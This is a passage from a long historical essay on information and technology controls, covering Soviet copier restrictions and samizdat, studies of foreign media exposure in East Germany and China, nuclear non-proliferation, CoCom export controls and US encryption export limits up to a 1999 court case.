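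Parts of this story are doubtful. Fridkin calls his machine the first in the world and says the American inventor Chester Carlson had only patented the idea. But Carlson made a copy in Queens on 22 October 1938, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Happy Birthday, Copy Machine!* (2013). Fridkin also says he had never heard of Carlson's work, but Bukker's *Xerox machine was invented by Russian physicist* says Fridkin got the idea from journals that described it.

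The reason for the removal is uncertain too. Fridkin recalls that the woman mentioned dissidents and that manuscripts by Alexander Solzhenitsyn were circulating then. But Fridkin was still a graduate student, which puts the visit before 1958, and Solzhenitsyn was unknown until 1962. In the passage of Fridkin's memoir that Bukker quotes, she says only that strangers might come into the room. She may have been enforcing a general rule about secrecy, and Fridkin may have added the mention of dissidents from memories of the next decade.

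### Locked rooms and type samples

Most of what is known about the later controls comes from people who worked under them. Sergo Mikoyan, whose father had been a senior Soviet leader, edited a magazine about Latin America at a Moscow research institute. In *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"* (2001), he writes that the secret police (KGB) and the Communist Party's propaganda department imposed special procedures for copiers in the early 1960s. The KGB couldn't stop state institutes from importing the machines, so it tried to control who used them. Mikoyan at first needed signed permission from the institute's director or deputy director to copy an article for his magazine, but the institute later let him sign for himself.

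An editor who had emigrated from Leningrad to Michigan described stricter conditions in The New York Review of Books in the late 1970s. A copier had to stand in a separate room with a barred window, or preferably no window, behind an iron door with many locks. An office worker who needed a copy had to fill in a form and get a supervisor's written permission. KGB representatives constantly reminded the operators how serious it would be to make unauthorized copies. Bukker adds that a logbook listed every copy.

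Several witnesses mention signed permission for copying. *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gives a first-hand account of the offices of the newspaper *Moscow News* in 1987. The newspaper kept six Xerox machines out of sight in a back office, and the official who signed the permission forms looked over the material. The claim about the iron door depends on the émigré editor's word, and the claim about the logbook depends on Bukker's, who gives no source for it. Mikoyan's date is also doubtful, because he names the KGB's Fifth Directorate for ideology, which did not exist until 1967.

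The written rules that Lezina found in KGB archives and describes in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* concern classified papers. Most workplaces, even bakeries and sewing factories, had a secret department, known from 1965 as the First department. Its staff registered, stored and copied secret documents, and other employees could get these documents only from them. The instruction that governed this work grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987, and was itself top secret. Every institute already had officials whose job was to control copying, and they were probably the ones who came for Fridkin's machine. But protecting state secrets can't explain why Mikoyan needed a signature to copy a published article about Latin America.

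Typewriters were too common to lock up. Instead, Mikoyan writes, offices and shops had to give the local KGB a sample sheet from every typewriter, so that it could trace any typed text to a machine. In one case the KGB used the samples to trace an underground journal with social-democratic views to the office of another institute's director, whose secretary had let her son-in-law use her typewriter. There were only a few dozen copies of the journal, but five or six young people went to jail for a year, and the director fired his secretary. The only typewriter Mikoyan knew of that the KGB could not trace was his own, which an East German factory had given to his father.

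Romania applied the same idea to private homes. According to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, a decree required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police from 28 April 1983, to stop people from typing anti-communist leaflets. This is probably a loose summary of the decree, since the piece is a light essay on the decline of the typewriter. The restrictions also covered copying machines, which are listed with typewriters in the contents of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* of 18 April 1983.

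Registration made typing leaflets riskier but did not restrict other media. Between 1985 and 1989, Irina Nistor, a translator for Romanian state television, secretly dubbed more than 3,000 smuggled Western films, according to The New Republic, and people bought tickets to watch them in living rooms. The dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in December 1989, six years after the decree.

### How samizdat got round the controls

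*Samizdat*, from the Russian words for "self" and "publishing house", was banned or uncensored writing that readers copied for one another. A typist put carbon paper between thin sheets, typed several copies at once and passed them to friends, some of whom typed the text again. People often had only one night to read a book before passing it on.

They could also bribe a copier operator. The émigré editor reports that a bar of chocolate or some cheap perfume bought a few copies, and that larger jobs cost 20 or 30 kopecks a page. An operator earned about 80 rubles a month (a ruble was 100 kopecks), and a pair of tights cost six or seven rubles. Operators eagerly copied music and drawings but were cautious about text, because they could go to prison over a rhyme that someone later judged anti-Soviet.

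At Mikoyan's institute, someone paid for copies of philosophical works by Nikolai Berdyaev and poems by the singer Vladimir Vysotsky. The director was furious when he found out, but his new orders only made the bribes larger. At *Moscow News*, staff got into the locked office after hours to make copies. The KGB tested the system by sending its people without passes to printing offices. They often succeeded in using the machines, and their superiors then reprimanded the office for lack of vigilance.

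Mikoyan writes that people in most institutions could almost always get round the restrictions, but he knew of no politically dangerous text that anyone had copied in his institute's printing section. The controls seem to have worked poorly on harmless material and much better on the material the authorities feared, because the operators themselves censored what they copied.

Writers also sent their texts abroad. In 1968 an American newspaper for Russian émigrés published an essay by the physicist Andrei Sakharov on progress, peaceful coexistence and intellectual freedom. *Samizdat 1968* (Corti, 2018) describes how a growing number of dissidents' texts then reached the West. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union, had a section for samizdat and read such texts back to Soviet listeners.

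The Wende Museum's *Samizdat and Surveillance* argues that police pressure helped samizdat spread. Soviet Jews who published their own journals had to build larger networks to evade the KGB, and its heavy presence in the big cities pushed their work into rural areas. But the museum gives no numbers, and arrests must also have frightened some people away.

### How far a typed text could travel

To estimate roughly how much difference a copier would have made, suppose a text is 100 pages long, a typist manages six pages an hour, and each typing produces six legible copies. One batch then takes about 17 hours. If two readers from each batch retype the text, the number of new batches doubles every round. After five rounds there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 batches, or 186 copies. If ten people read each copy, the text reaches 1,860 readers.

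The table compares this with a copier that makes seven pages a minute, about the speed of the Xerox 914, an American office copier first sold in 1959. The last column uses the émigré editor's prices.

| Copies of a 100-page text | Hours of typing | Hours on a copier | Bribe for the copier operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 1.4 | 120–180 rubles |
| 36 | 100 | 9 | 720–1,080 rubles |
| 186 | 517 | 44 | 3,720–5,580 rubles |

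The copier was about twelve times as fast as typing, but the bribe for 186 copies came to four to six years of an operator's pay. Typing cost little money, though it took volunteers' time. For ordinary readers, the controls on copiers therefore worked like a heavy tax, much as Britain's ban on exporting machinery did for foreign mills, but with a risk of prison as well.

The number of typed copies depends mostly on how many readers are willing to type. If only one reader from each batch types more copies, five rounds produce 30 copies instead of 186. If three do, they produce 726. The KGB's type samples therefore look more useful than a few arrests would suggest, because each arrest could discourage everyone who heard about it from typing. With a copier, one person with a key could do the work of all 31 typists. Radio could reach far more people than either, since anyone with a short-wave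 set might hear a single smuggled manuscript read on air.

### Why the controls ended

In 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the American journalism professor Donald Shanor published a book on Soviet censorship. According to *Next, Magnitizdat* (Laber, 1985), Shanor argued that if Soviet leaders welcomed new information technology, their citizens would learn far more than the censors allowed, but if they refused it, the country would soon fall behind other advanced nations. He expected the state to lose control of private use of the technology in the long run.

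The restrictions were already harming the country. Mikoyan says the permission system hindered researchers and many officials, though he doesn't estimate the loss. Fridkin's colleagues lost a quick way to copy foreign research. The Soviet Union had a working copier six years before the Xerox 914 went on sale, but by the 1960s it was buying Western machines for the government, the KGB and the Academy of Sciences. Fridkin attributes this to better engineering in America and Britain. A domestic industry would have struggled anyway because so few offices were allowed to have a copier.

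Computers were also scarce. In 1987 *Moscow News* had no immediate plans to computerize, and some of its writers still worked in longhand. Soviet policy was only partly to blame, because Western embargoes also limited computer sales. Washington eased them for many desktop models in 1989, as Time's *O.K. to Log On, Comrades* reported.

Even under Gorbachev, officials were reluctant to let copiers out of state hands. The government began to allow cooperatives, which were small private businesses, but kept some activities closed or restricted. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Proscribed Areas of Cooperative Activity* reproduces an official list of these activities from the late 1980s, which includes the manufacture of copying equipment and the sale of printed matter.

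The state lifted its controls on copiers in 1989, according to Cobb Technologies, an American office-equipment dealer, which cites a Los Angeles Times report headlined "Soviets Free the Dreaded Photocopier". By then the government was retreating from censorship more broadly. In November 1988 it had stopped jamming the American station Radio Liberty for the first time in 38 years. It gave no reason, but a Voice of America spokeswoman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stop Jamming Radio Liberty 1st Time in 38 Years* that this would save a lot of money. In September 1989 legislative committees approved a bill to let citizens publish without prior approval, according to *This Day In History*. Two months later the Politburo, the party's top committee, considered a proposal for the free distribution of foreign media, according to the Wilson Center's *Excerpt from Protocol No. 182 of the Meeting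 of the Politburo* (1989).

Economic worries help explain why Gorbachev wanted reform, but the timing suggests that the leaders lifted the controls on copiers because they had already decided to tolerate the texts and so had little reason to guard the machines.

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell that same autumn, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Lifting the controls may have contributed, but Gorbachev had also allowed contested elections and declined to send troops to save his allies. Either change could have done far more damage to the system than easier access to a few thousand photocopiers.

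### West German television in East Germany

Keeping information from people helps a ruler only if they would have sought it out and turned against him because of it. Nobody tested this in the Soviet Union while the controls were in force, but East Germany had something close to a natural experiment. Most East Germans could watch West German television, and many scholars thought it had undermined the government, but hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used this difference in reception to measure how West German television affected people's political views.

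Their data came from a survey that a state institute for youth research conducted between November 1988 and February 1989 and kept secret. It covered 3,564 people in eight districts, with an average age of 23. To convince respondents that their answers were anonymous, the researchers handed out unmarked questionnaires to whole groups and collected them in a sealed urn.

A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, because people who disliked the government had more reason to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. Among those who answered the question, 98 per cent outside Dresden watched West German television at least occasionally, compared with 32 per cent in Dresden. To find the effect of watching, they divided the difference in support for the government by the difference in viewing:

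effect = (support elsewhere − support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

If support were 0.10 points higher outside Dresden, for example, the effect would be 0.10 ÷ 0.66, or about 0.15 points. This is the effect on people who watched if they could get the signal and didn't if they couldn't. The estimate is valid only if, apart from reception, Dresden resembled the other districts in everything that affected support. Kern and Hainmueller found that its living conditions and votes in the 1946 elections were close to average, and East Germans moved house so rarely that few could have left Dresden for better reception.

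Kern and Hainmueller found that television made people more supportive of the government. Survey respondents rated from 1 to 4 how far they agreed with three statements: that they believed in Marxism-Leninism, that they felt attached to East Germany, and that the state used its power in line with their views. Watching raised agreement by 0.15 to 0.26 points, or 5 to 9 per cent of the average answers, which were between 2.7 and 3.0. Kern and Hainmueller report 11 to 15 per cent, apparently because they count the lowest answer as zero.

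The most likely explanation is that people watched for fun. Viewers were more satisfied with their leisure options, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale. They also felt slightly less attached to West Germany, perhaps because they had seen its crime and unemployment, but that result could be due to chance.

Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per thousand residents, while the average for the eight districts was 7.45. Within the district, counties with no signal averaged 6.03 a year between 1985 and 1988, compared with 2.82 in counties with at least partial reception.

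The East German government changed its mind about foreign television too. In 1961 party youth squads tore down hundreds of aerials that pointed west. In the 1980s, when the postal authorities wanted to remove an illegal satellite dish in Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials objected. They said residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials had a reason to exaggerate, since they wanted to keep the dish. In August 1988 the East German Politburo lifted nearly all restrictions on private dishes.

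People in the Soviet Union seem to have had the same appetite for entertainment. Estonians could pick up Finnish television, and in June 1987 people drove for hours to the Tallinn area to watch the erotic film *Emmanuelle*, The New Republic reports. Soviet office workers who bribed copier operators also mostly wanted copies of songs, pictures and poems. Unrestricted access to copiers might have made Soviet life more pleasant, as television did in East Germany.

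But the study measures the effect of the whole schedule, including films and game shows, so it can't isolate the effect of the news programmes. A samizdat reader who borrowed Solzhenitsyn's account of the labour camps for a night got the politics without the entertainment. The survey also ended nine months before the Berlin Wall opened. By then, between 85 and 90 per cent of East Germans regularly watched West German television, and any goodwill this had produced towards their government did not keep it in power.

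### Uncensored internet for Beijing students

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Chen and Yang ran an experiment on the demand for banned news. They recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing, though a Stanford summary, SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, puts the number at 1,400. A control group kept the ordinary censored internet. The researchers randomly chose other students to receive 18 months of free access to a tool that bypassed the censorship. Some of these students also received four months of encouragement to visit blocked Western news sites, including small payments for quizzes that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

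Students who received only the tool spent almost no time on foreign news. Encouragement made students 14 percentage points, or 25 per cent, more likely to activate the tool, which implies a rise from about 56 to 70 per cent. Encouraged students kept reading a little after the payments stopped. According to a summary of the results by Lantern, which makes software for avoiding censorship, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than students who had received only the tool. By the end, 23 per cent of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access.

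The reading made encouraged students more knowledgeable about current events, more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, more sceptical of the government, and more likely to plan to leave the country. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile. Students passed on only a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculate from these results that Chinese censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet.

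If Soviet citizens had been like these students, unlocking the copiers would have changed little by itself, because most people would not have looked for political texts. But samizdat usually came with encouragement. A friend chose the text, took a risk to deliver it and wanted it back in the morning, which is stronger encouragement than a $2.50 payment for a quiz. This evidence suggests that the KGB was right to think the texts could change readers' minds, and that its best protection was that they circulated only in small circles.

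The comparison has limits. Soviet citizens may have wanted foreign news much more than the Beijing students did, because they had empty shops and dull newspapers, while the students had plenty of legal entertainment online and had grown up during an economic boom. Chen and Yang measured beliefs and plans, and a student who plans to study abroad is no immediate danger to the Communist Party.

The effect of foreign news also depends on its content. *Information from Abroad*, a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, found that people who chose to read fairly positive Western reports about foreign countries could end up with a better opinion of China. Reading Solzhenitsyn would not have improved a Soviet reader's opinion of the Soviet Union in this way, because he wrote about the country's own camps.

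## Nuclear technology, strategic exports and encryption, 1946 to 2000

The United States and its allies kept computers and machine tools from the Soviet government, which was itself keeping copiers from its citizens. They had earlier tried to stop it from getting the atomic bomb, and from the 1970s the American government also tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. Nuclear weapons are the hardest of these cases to judge. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, so limiting the number of states able to start one protects everybody, but the limits also favoured the states that already had the bomb.

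### The American monopoly

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave a five-member civilian commission ownership of all the country's fissionable material (plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Anyone transferring or exporting mined uranium or thorium needed a licence. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material, and had to describe such inventions to the commission within 60 days.

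According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was the first American statute to set up a programme for restricting information. It defined "restricted data" as all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power, unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it. The definition applied wherever the data came from, so it could cover something a physicist worked out alone at home. Passing such data on could bring the death penalty if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Before anyone new could see the data, the FBI had to investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty". Texas later demanded a similar oath from its pharmacists, but there was a much better reason to vet people who handled atomic data.

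Congress also worried about how the monopoly might affect the balance of power within the United States. The commission had to refuse or limit any licence that might help a company monopolise a new atomic industry. Before licensing a new civilian use, it had to report to Congress on the likely social, political and economic effects, then wait 90 days. The president had to approve bomb production at least once a year.

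The Act also stopped the commission from sharing information on industrial uses with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, a year after Congress relaxed the rule slightly in *Public Law 235* (1951).

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reports that five days earlier American intelligence had circulated an estimate that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviets succeeded sooner partly because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on secrets from the wartime bomb project before the Act existed, so the Act protected a design that its main target already had.

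### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own all the world's fissile material. The committee thought inspection was a poor way to control the bomb, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear plant. One reason, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat.

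President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators and a rule that no member of the Security Council could veto those penalties. Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to trace the Soviet response to the plan. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced it in October 1946 as a device for preserving the American monopoly. A scientific adviser had warned him that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject inspection. Molotov then proposed inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where his government had a veto, and Stalin agreed. On 31 December, ten of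 the twelve members of the UN's atomic commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Molotov's charge was partly fair, because other states would have had to stop work while the United States kept its bombs and its expertise for years. But a more generous offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for him, was certain forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

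### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to give them to anyone or help others to build them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming.

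UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* shows how unequal these terms are. Article IX counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, and no other country can qualify. Article III requires inspections only in the states without bombs. Article VIII says an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any of the five can block a change to its own privileges, which is what Levinson and Sachs call formal entrenchment.

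Article X of the NPT called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. This gave the treaty's critics the kind of leverage the House of Commons had used to end press licensing in England, when it let the licensing law expire. The members gave up that leverage in 1995 by extending the treaty indefinitely, though a member can still leave on three months' notice.

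India had helped to start the talks but refused to sign the treaty. It wanted one that balanced the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, in line with a 1965 UN resolution. Indian diplomats objected that the treaty stopped new countries from getting the bomb while letting the existing nuclear states build as many as they liked, and that it required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. After India's tests of 1998, the politician Jaswant Singh called the system "nuclear apartheid".

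The treaty's text supported the objection. India also had a strong interest in making it, because China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, before the treaty's cut-off date for recognised nuclear powers. India exploded a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries responded by forming a group to coordinate their nuclear export controls, and India again had no part in writing the rules.

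The nuclear states have done more about Article VI than their critics sometimes admit, but much less than it seems to promise. The world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). But SIPRI expects the total to start rising, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In May the NPT's review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row. Its president called this "disastrous for this regime", according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) partly blames the five recognised nuclear states for resisting serious talks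 on disarmament.

In 2017, frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), 101 countries had joined it or begun to by December 2026, but no country with nuclear weapons had.

### What inspectors can find

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects members that have promised not to build bombs. Its inspectors compare a government's records of nuclear material with what they measure, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves material between visits. At first they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but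 accepting it is voluntary.

The argument that the system works rests on its good record. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, only North Korea has ever withdrawn from the treaty, and no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to it and its inspections. Inspection also makes cheating more expensive, because a government has to build duplicate plants in secret.

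North Korea shows the limits of that record. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, ran the reactor that produced its plutonium while it was a member, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Article IV allows members to develop civilian nuclear technology under inspection, so a country can learn most of what it needs to build a bomb before it leaves the treaty.

### The bombs that nobody built

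In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, 15 or 20 by 1975, and possibly 25 by the end of the 1970s (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons, and seven in 1975, counting India, which had carried out a single test. SIPRI now counts nine: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

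Kennedy's numbers have become the standard evidence that the NPT succeeded, but he was arguing for a nuclear test ban, and his warning applied only if talks on the ban failed. Five months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban. Yusuf overstates the forecast by reporting that Kennedy expected 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states, when he was giving totals.

A month before Kennedy spoke, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a more accurate forecast, which listed eight countries that might build bombs within ten years or so: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them did, although South Africa took longer and later dismantled its weapons. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995, about four times the real number.

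Yusuf blames the high forecasts partly on alarmism and partly on a habit of confusing ability with intent. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, measured technical and industrial capacity and concluded that twelve more countries could each make a few plutonium bombs within five years. The British politician Denis Healey wrote the same year that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Canada, Sweden and Switzerland were on the association's list, but none of them built a bomb.

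Many of these countries did not need a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them. In 1960 American intelligence predicted that West European governments would not build their own as long as they trusted that promise. Washington also used threats in the 1970s to press South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their security, to stop secret weapons work. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the slow spread of nuclear weapons to treaties, American security commitments and penalties for governments caught pursuing them.

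Separating the treaty's effect from the others is very difficult. A second CSIS article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, discusses thirteen quantitative studies with conflicting results and whether statistics can answer the question. Governments that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to sign, so members would look more restrained than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. The treaty probably helped undecided governments by giving them some assurance about their neighbours.

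The forecasts are also a flawed basis for comparison. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials shared a view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that narrowed the policies they could imagine. Anyone who assumes that nuclear weapons naturally spread will credit some policy for every country that doesn't have them.

The NPT is therefore probably a safety restriction, and it certainly entrenches the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. How much it adds to their power is less clear. The United States and the Soviet Union would have been dominant in 1968 under any treaty. Britain and France probably gained more, since without it a dozen other rich countries could have matched their arsenals.

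### CoCom's lists

Three months after the Soviet test, the United States and several West European governments agreed in Paris to coordinate a much wider embargo. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, eventually had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty established it, and it could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the common rules through its own export controls.

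CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear equipment and one for industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments because it covered computers, electronics and machine tools that ordinary factories also wanted. An entry usually limited a technical feature, such as a computer's speed or the number of directions in which a machine could cut at once. These limits went out of date quickly, and by the late 1980s some personal computers in Western shops exceeded them.

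Every decision had to be unanimous, so any one government could stop a product from being added to the list or removed from it. Exceptions for particular sales also needed every government's agreement. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States vetoed most exceptions for Soviet buyers, which extended its policy to every member for most of the 1980s.

The rule gave Washington less control over the list itself. A 1951 law threatened to cut off American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but the threat mattered less as Western Europe recovered. In 1954 the allies secured a large reduction in the list. In 1957 Britain stopped applying the stricter limits on trade with China, and other members followed. In 1963 a reporter told Kennedy that the main European allies had reportedly quadrupled their trade with the Soviet Union in eight years.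 Kennedy answered that there was "pressure always to dilute this list" and that NATO countries had generally observed it.

### The propeller machines

The most famous breach began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell four large milling machines to a Soviet buyer. The machines could shape ship propellers by cutting along nine axes. CoCom banned machines that could control more than two axes at once, so the company described them as a simpler model on its export licence application. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computerised controls. By 1984 the machines were in use at a Leningrad shipyard.

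The trick was as simple as that of the British exporter who called his cloth-finishing cutters "chaff cutters" to get round the machinery laws. Officials relied on what the seller wrote on the form. An employee of a trading firm involved in the sale wrote to CoCom at the end of 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denial. The story became public in 1987, and some members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and in 1988 Congress barred the subsidiary's products from the United States for three years.

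*Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes quieter Soviet propellers to the sale. But Soviet submarines were becoming quieter before the machines were running, so it is doubtful that the machines mattered as much as people said. Since the late 1960s John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, had been selling the Soviet Union secrets that revealed how easily the US Navy could track Soviet submarines. The machines probably helped a programme already under way, and they would have been useful for years because each one could make many propellers.

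### Delay and cost

No one has a reliable figure for how many years CoCom's embargo delayed Soviet technology. The CIA estimated in 1985 that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years, but this doesn't show how much of the gap the embargo caused. The Soviet Union had a planned economy and kept its copiers locked up, so it would have struggled with computers anyway. The CIA also had a reason to stress the shrinking lead, since its report argued that the Soviet Union was stealing too much Western technology.

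The same report has better evidence for one weapon. According to Soviet documents that French intelligence had obtained from a KGB officer, Soviet officials believed that stolen papers on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of development. If they were right, keeping those papers secret would have delayed them by that long. But officials in a spying programme like to report large savings, and we can infer little about the rest of the economy from one radar.

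In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that national-security export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2 per cent of national output, along with 188,000 jobs. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion, and lost sales to the Soviet bloc and China for only $1.4 billion. Customers in friendly countries had found American licences slow and unpredictable and had bought elsewhere. The $9.3 billion also covers American rules that went beyond CoCom's, so it overstates the cost of the common embargo.

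CoCom probably met its main aim of keeping the West ahead in military electronics, at modest economic cost. It is much less clear that the West would have lost its lead without it. Members wound CoCom up in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, included Russia from the start and let each government decide what to license, so no member could veto another's sale.

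### How many keys?

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of *k* binary digits, or bits, so it has 2^*k* possible values. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try keys one at a time, which is called a brute-force search. On average, the eavesdropper finds the right key after trying half of them.

Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of searching for it. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. At the same speed, a 56-bit search would have taken him 26 years.

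Purpose-built hardware was much faster. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, demonstrated a machine that cost less than $250,000 and tested about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possibilities. The table gives the average time such a machine would need to find keys of different lengths.

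| Key length | Possible keys | Average search time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.2 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 6 × 10^19 years |

A rich government could build thousands of these machines and search for a 64-bit key in hours. Even a billion of them would take 60 billion years to find a 128-bit key. A limit on key length therefore determines who can read a message. By brute force, a student could break a 40-bit key and a well-funded organisation could break a 56-bit key, but nobody could break a 128-bit key.

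### Why Washington treated software as a weapon

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications for the American government, and strong encryption abroad would have made some of them unreadable. The government therefore put encryption on the same export control list as tanks and missiles. From 1992 it allowed companies to export mass-market software fairly easily if it used encryption keys of 40 bits or less. Americans could use keys of any length at home.

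The export rules also affected Americans. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to produce a 128-bit version for the United States and a 40-bit version for everyone else, and many Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to get. In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip for telephones, which would have given buyers strong encryption while officials kept copies of the keys, but it was never widely adopted. Critics suspected that the export rules had the same purpose as the chip, and that the government was using them to keep strong encryption from becoming normal at home without having to get a law through Congress.

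The officials had a real safety argument, since terrorists and kidnappers could use unbreakable codes too. But weak codes exposed ordinary people to thieves and foreign spies. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, many of whose members had received secret briefings, concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

### How the controls ended

Foreign companies had no reason to stop at 40 bits. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Much of the mathematics had been in open journals since the 1970s, so a competent programmer anywhere could write the software, and an American ban mostly affected which country sold it.

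Free programs crossed borders even more easily. In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charges. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that its export controls did not cover Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which printed encryption code, but that a floppy disk of the same code was a munition and needed a licence. Because the rules did not cover printed books, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions a programmer writes, as a book in 1995. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned and proofread more than 6,000 printed pages of a newer version to produce a working program that had been exported legally.

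Such cases made the rules look absurd and suggested that source code might be speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish and discuss an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to block publication in advance, without prompt review by a judge. Locke had made a similar complaint about the licensing of books three centuries earlier. The court later agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling never became final.

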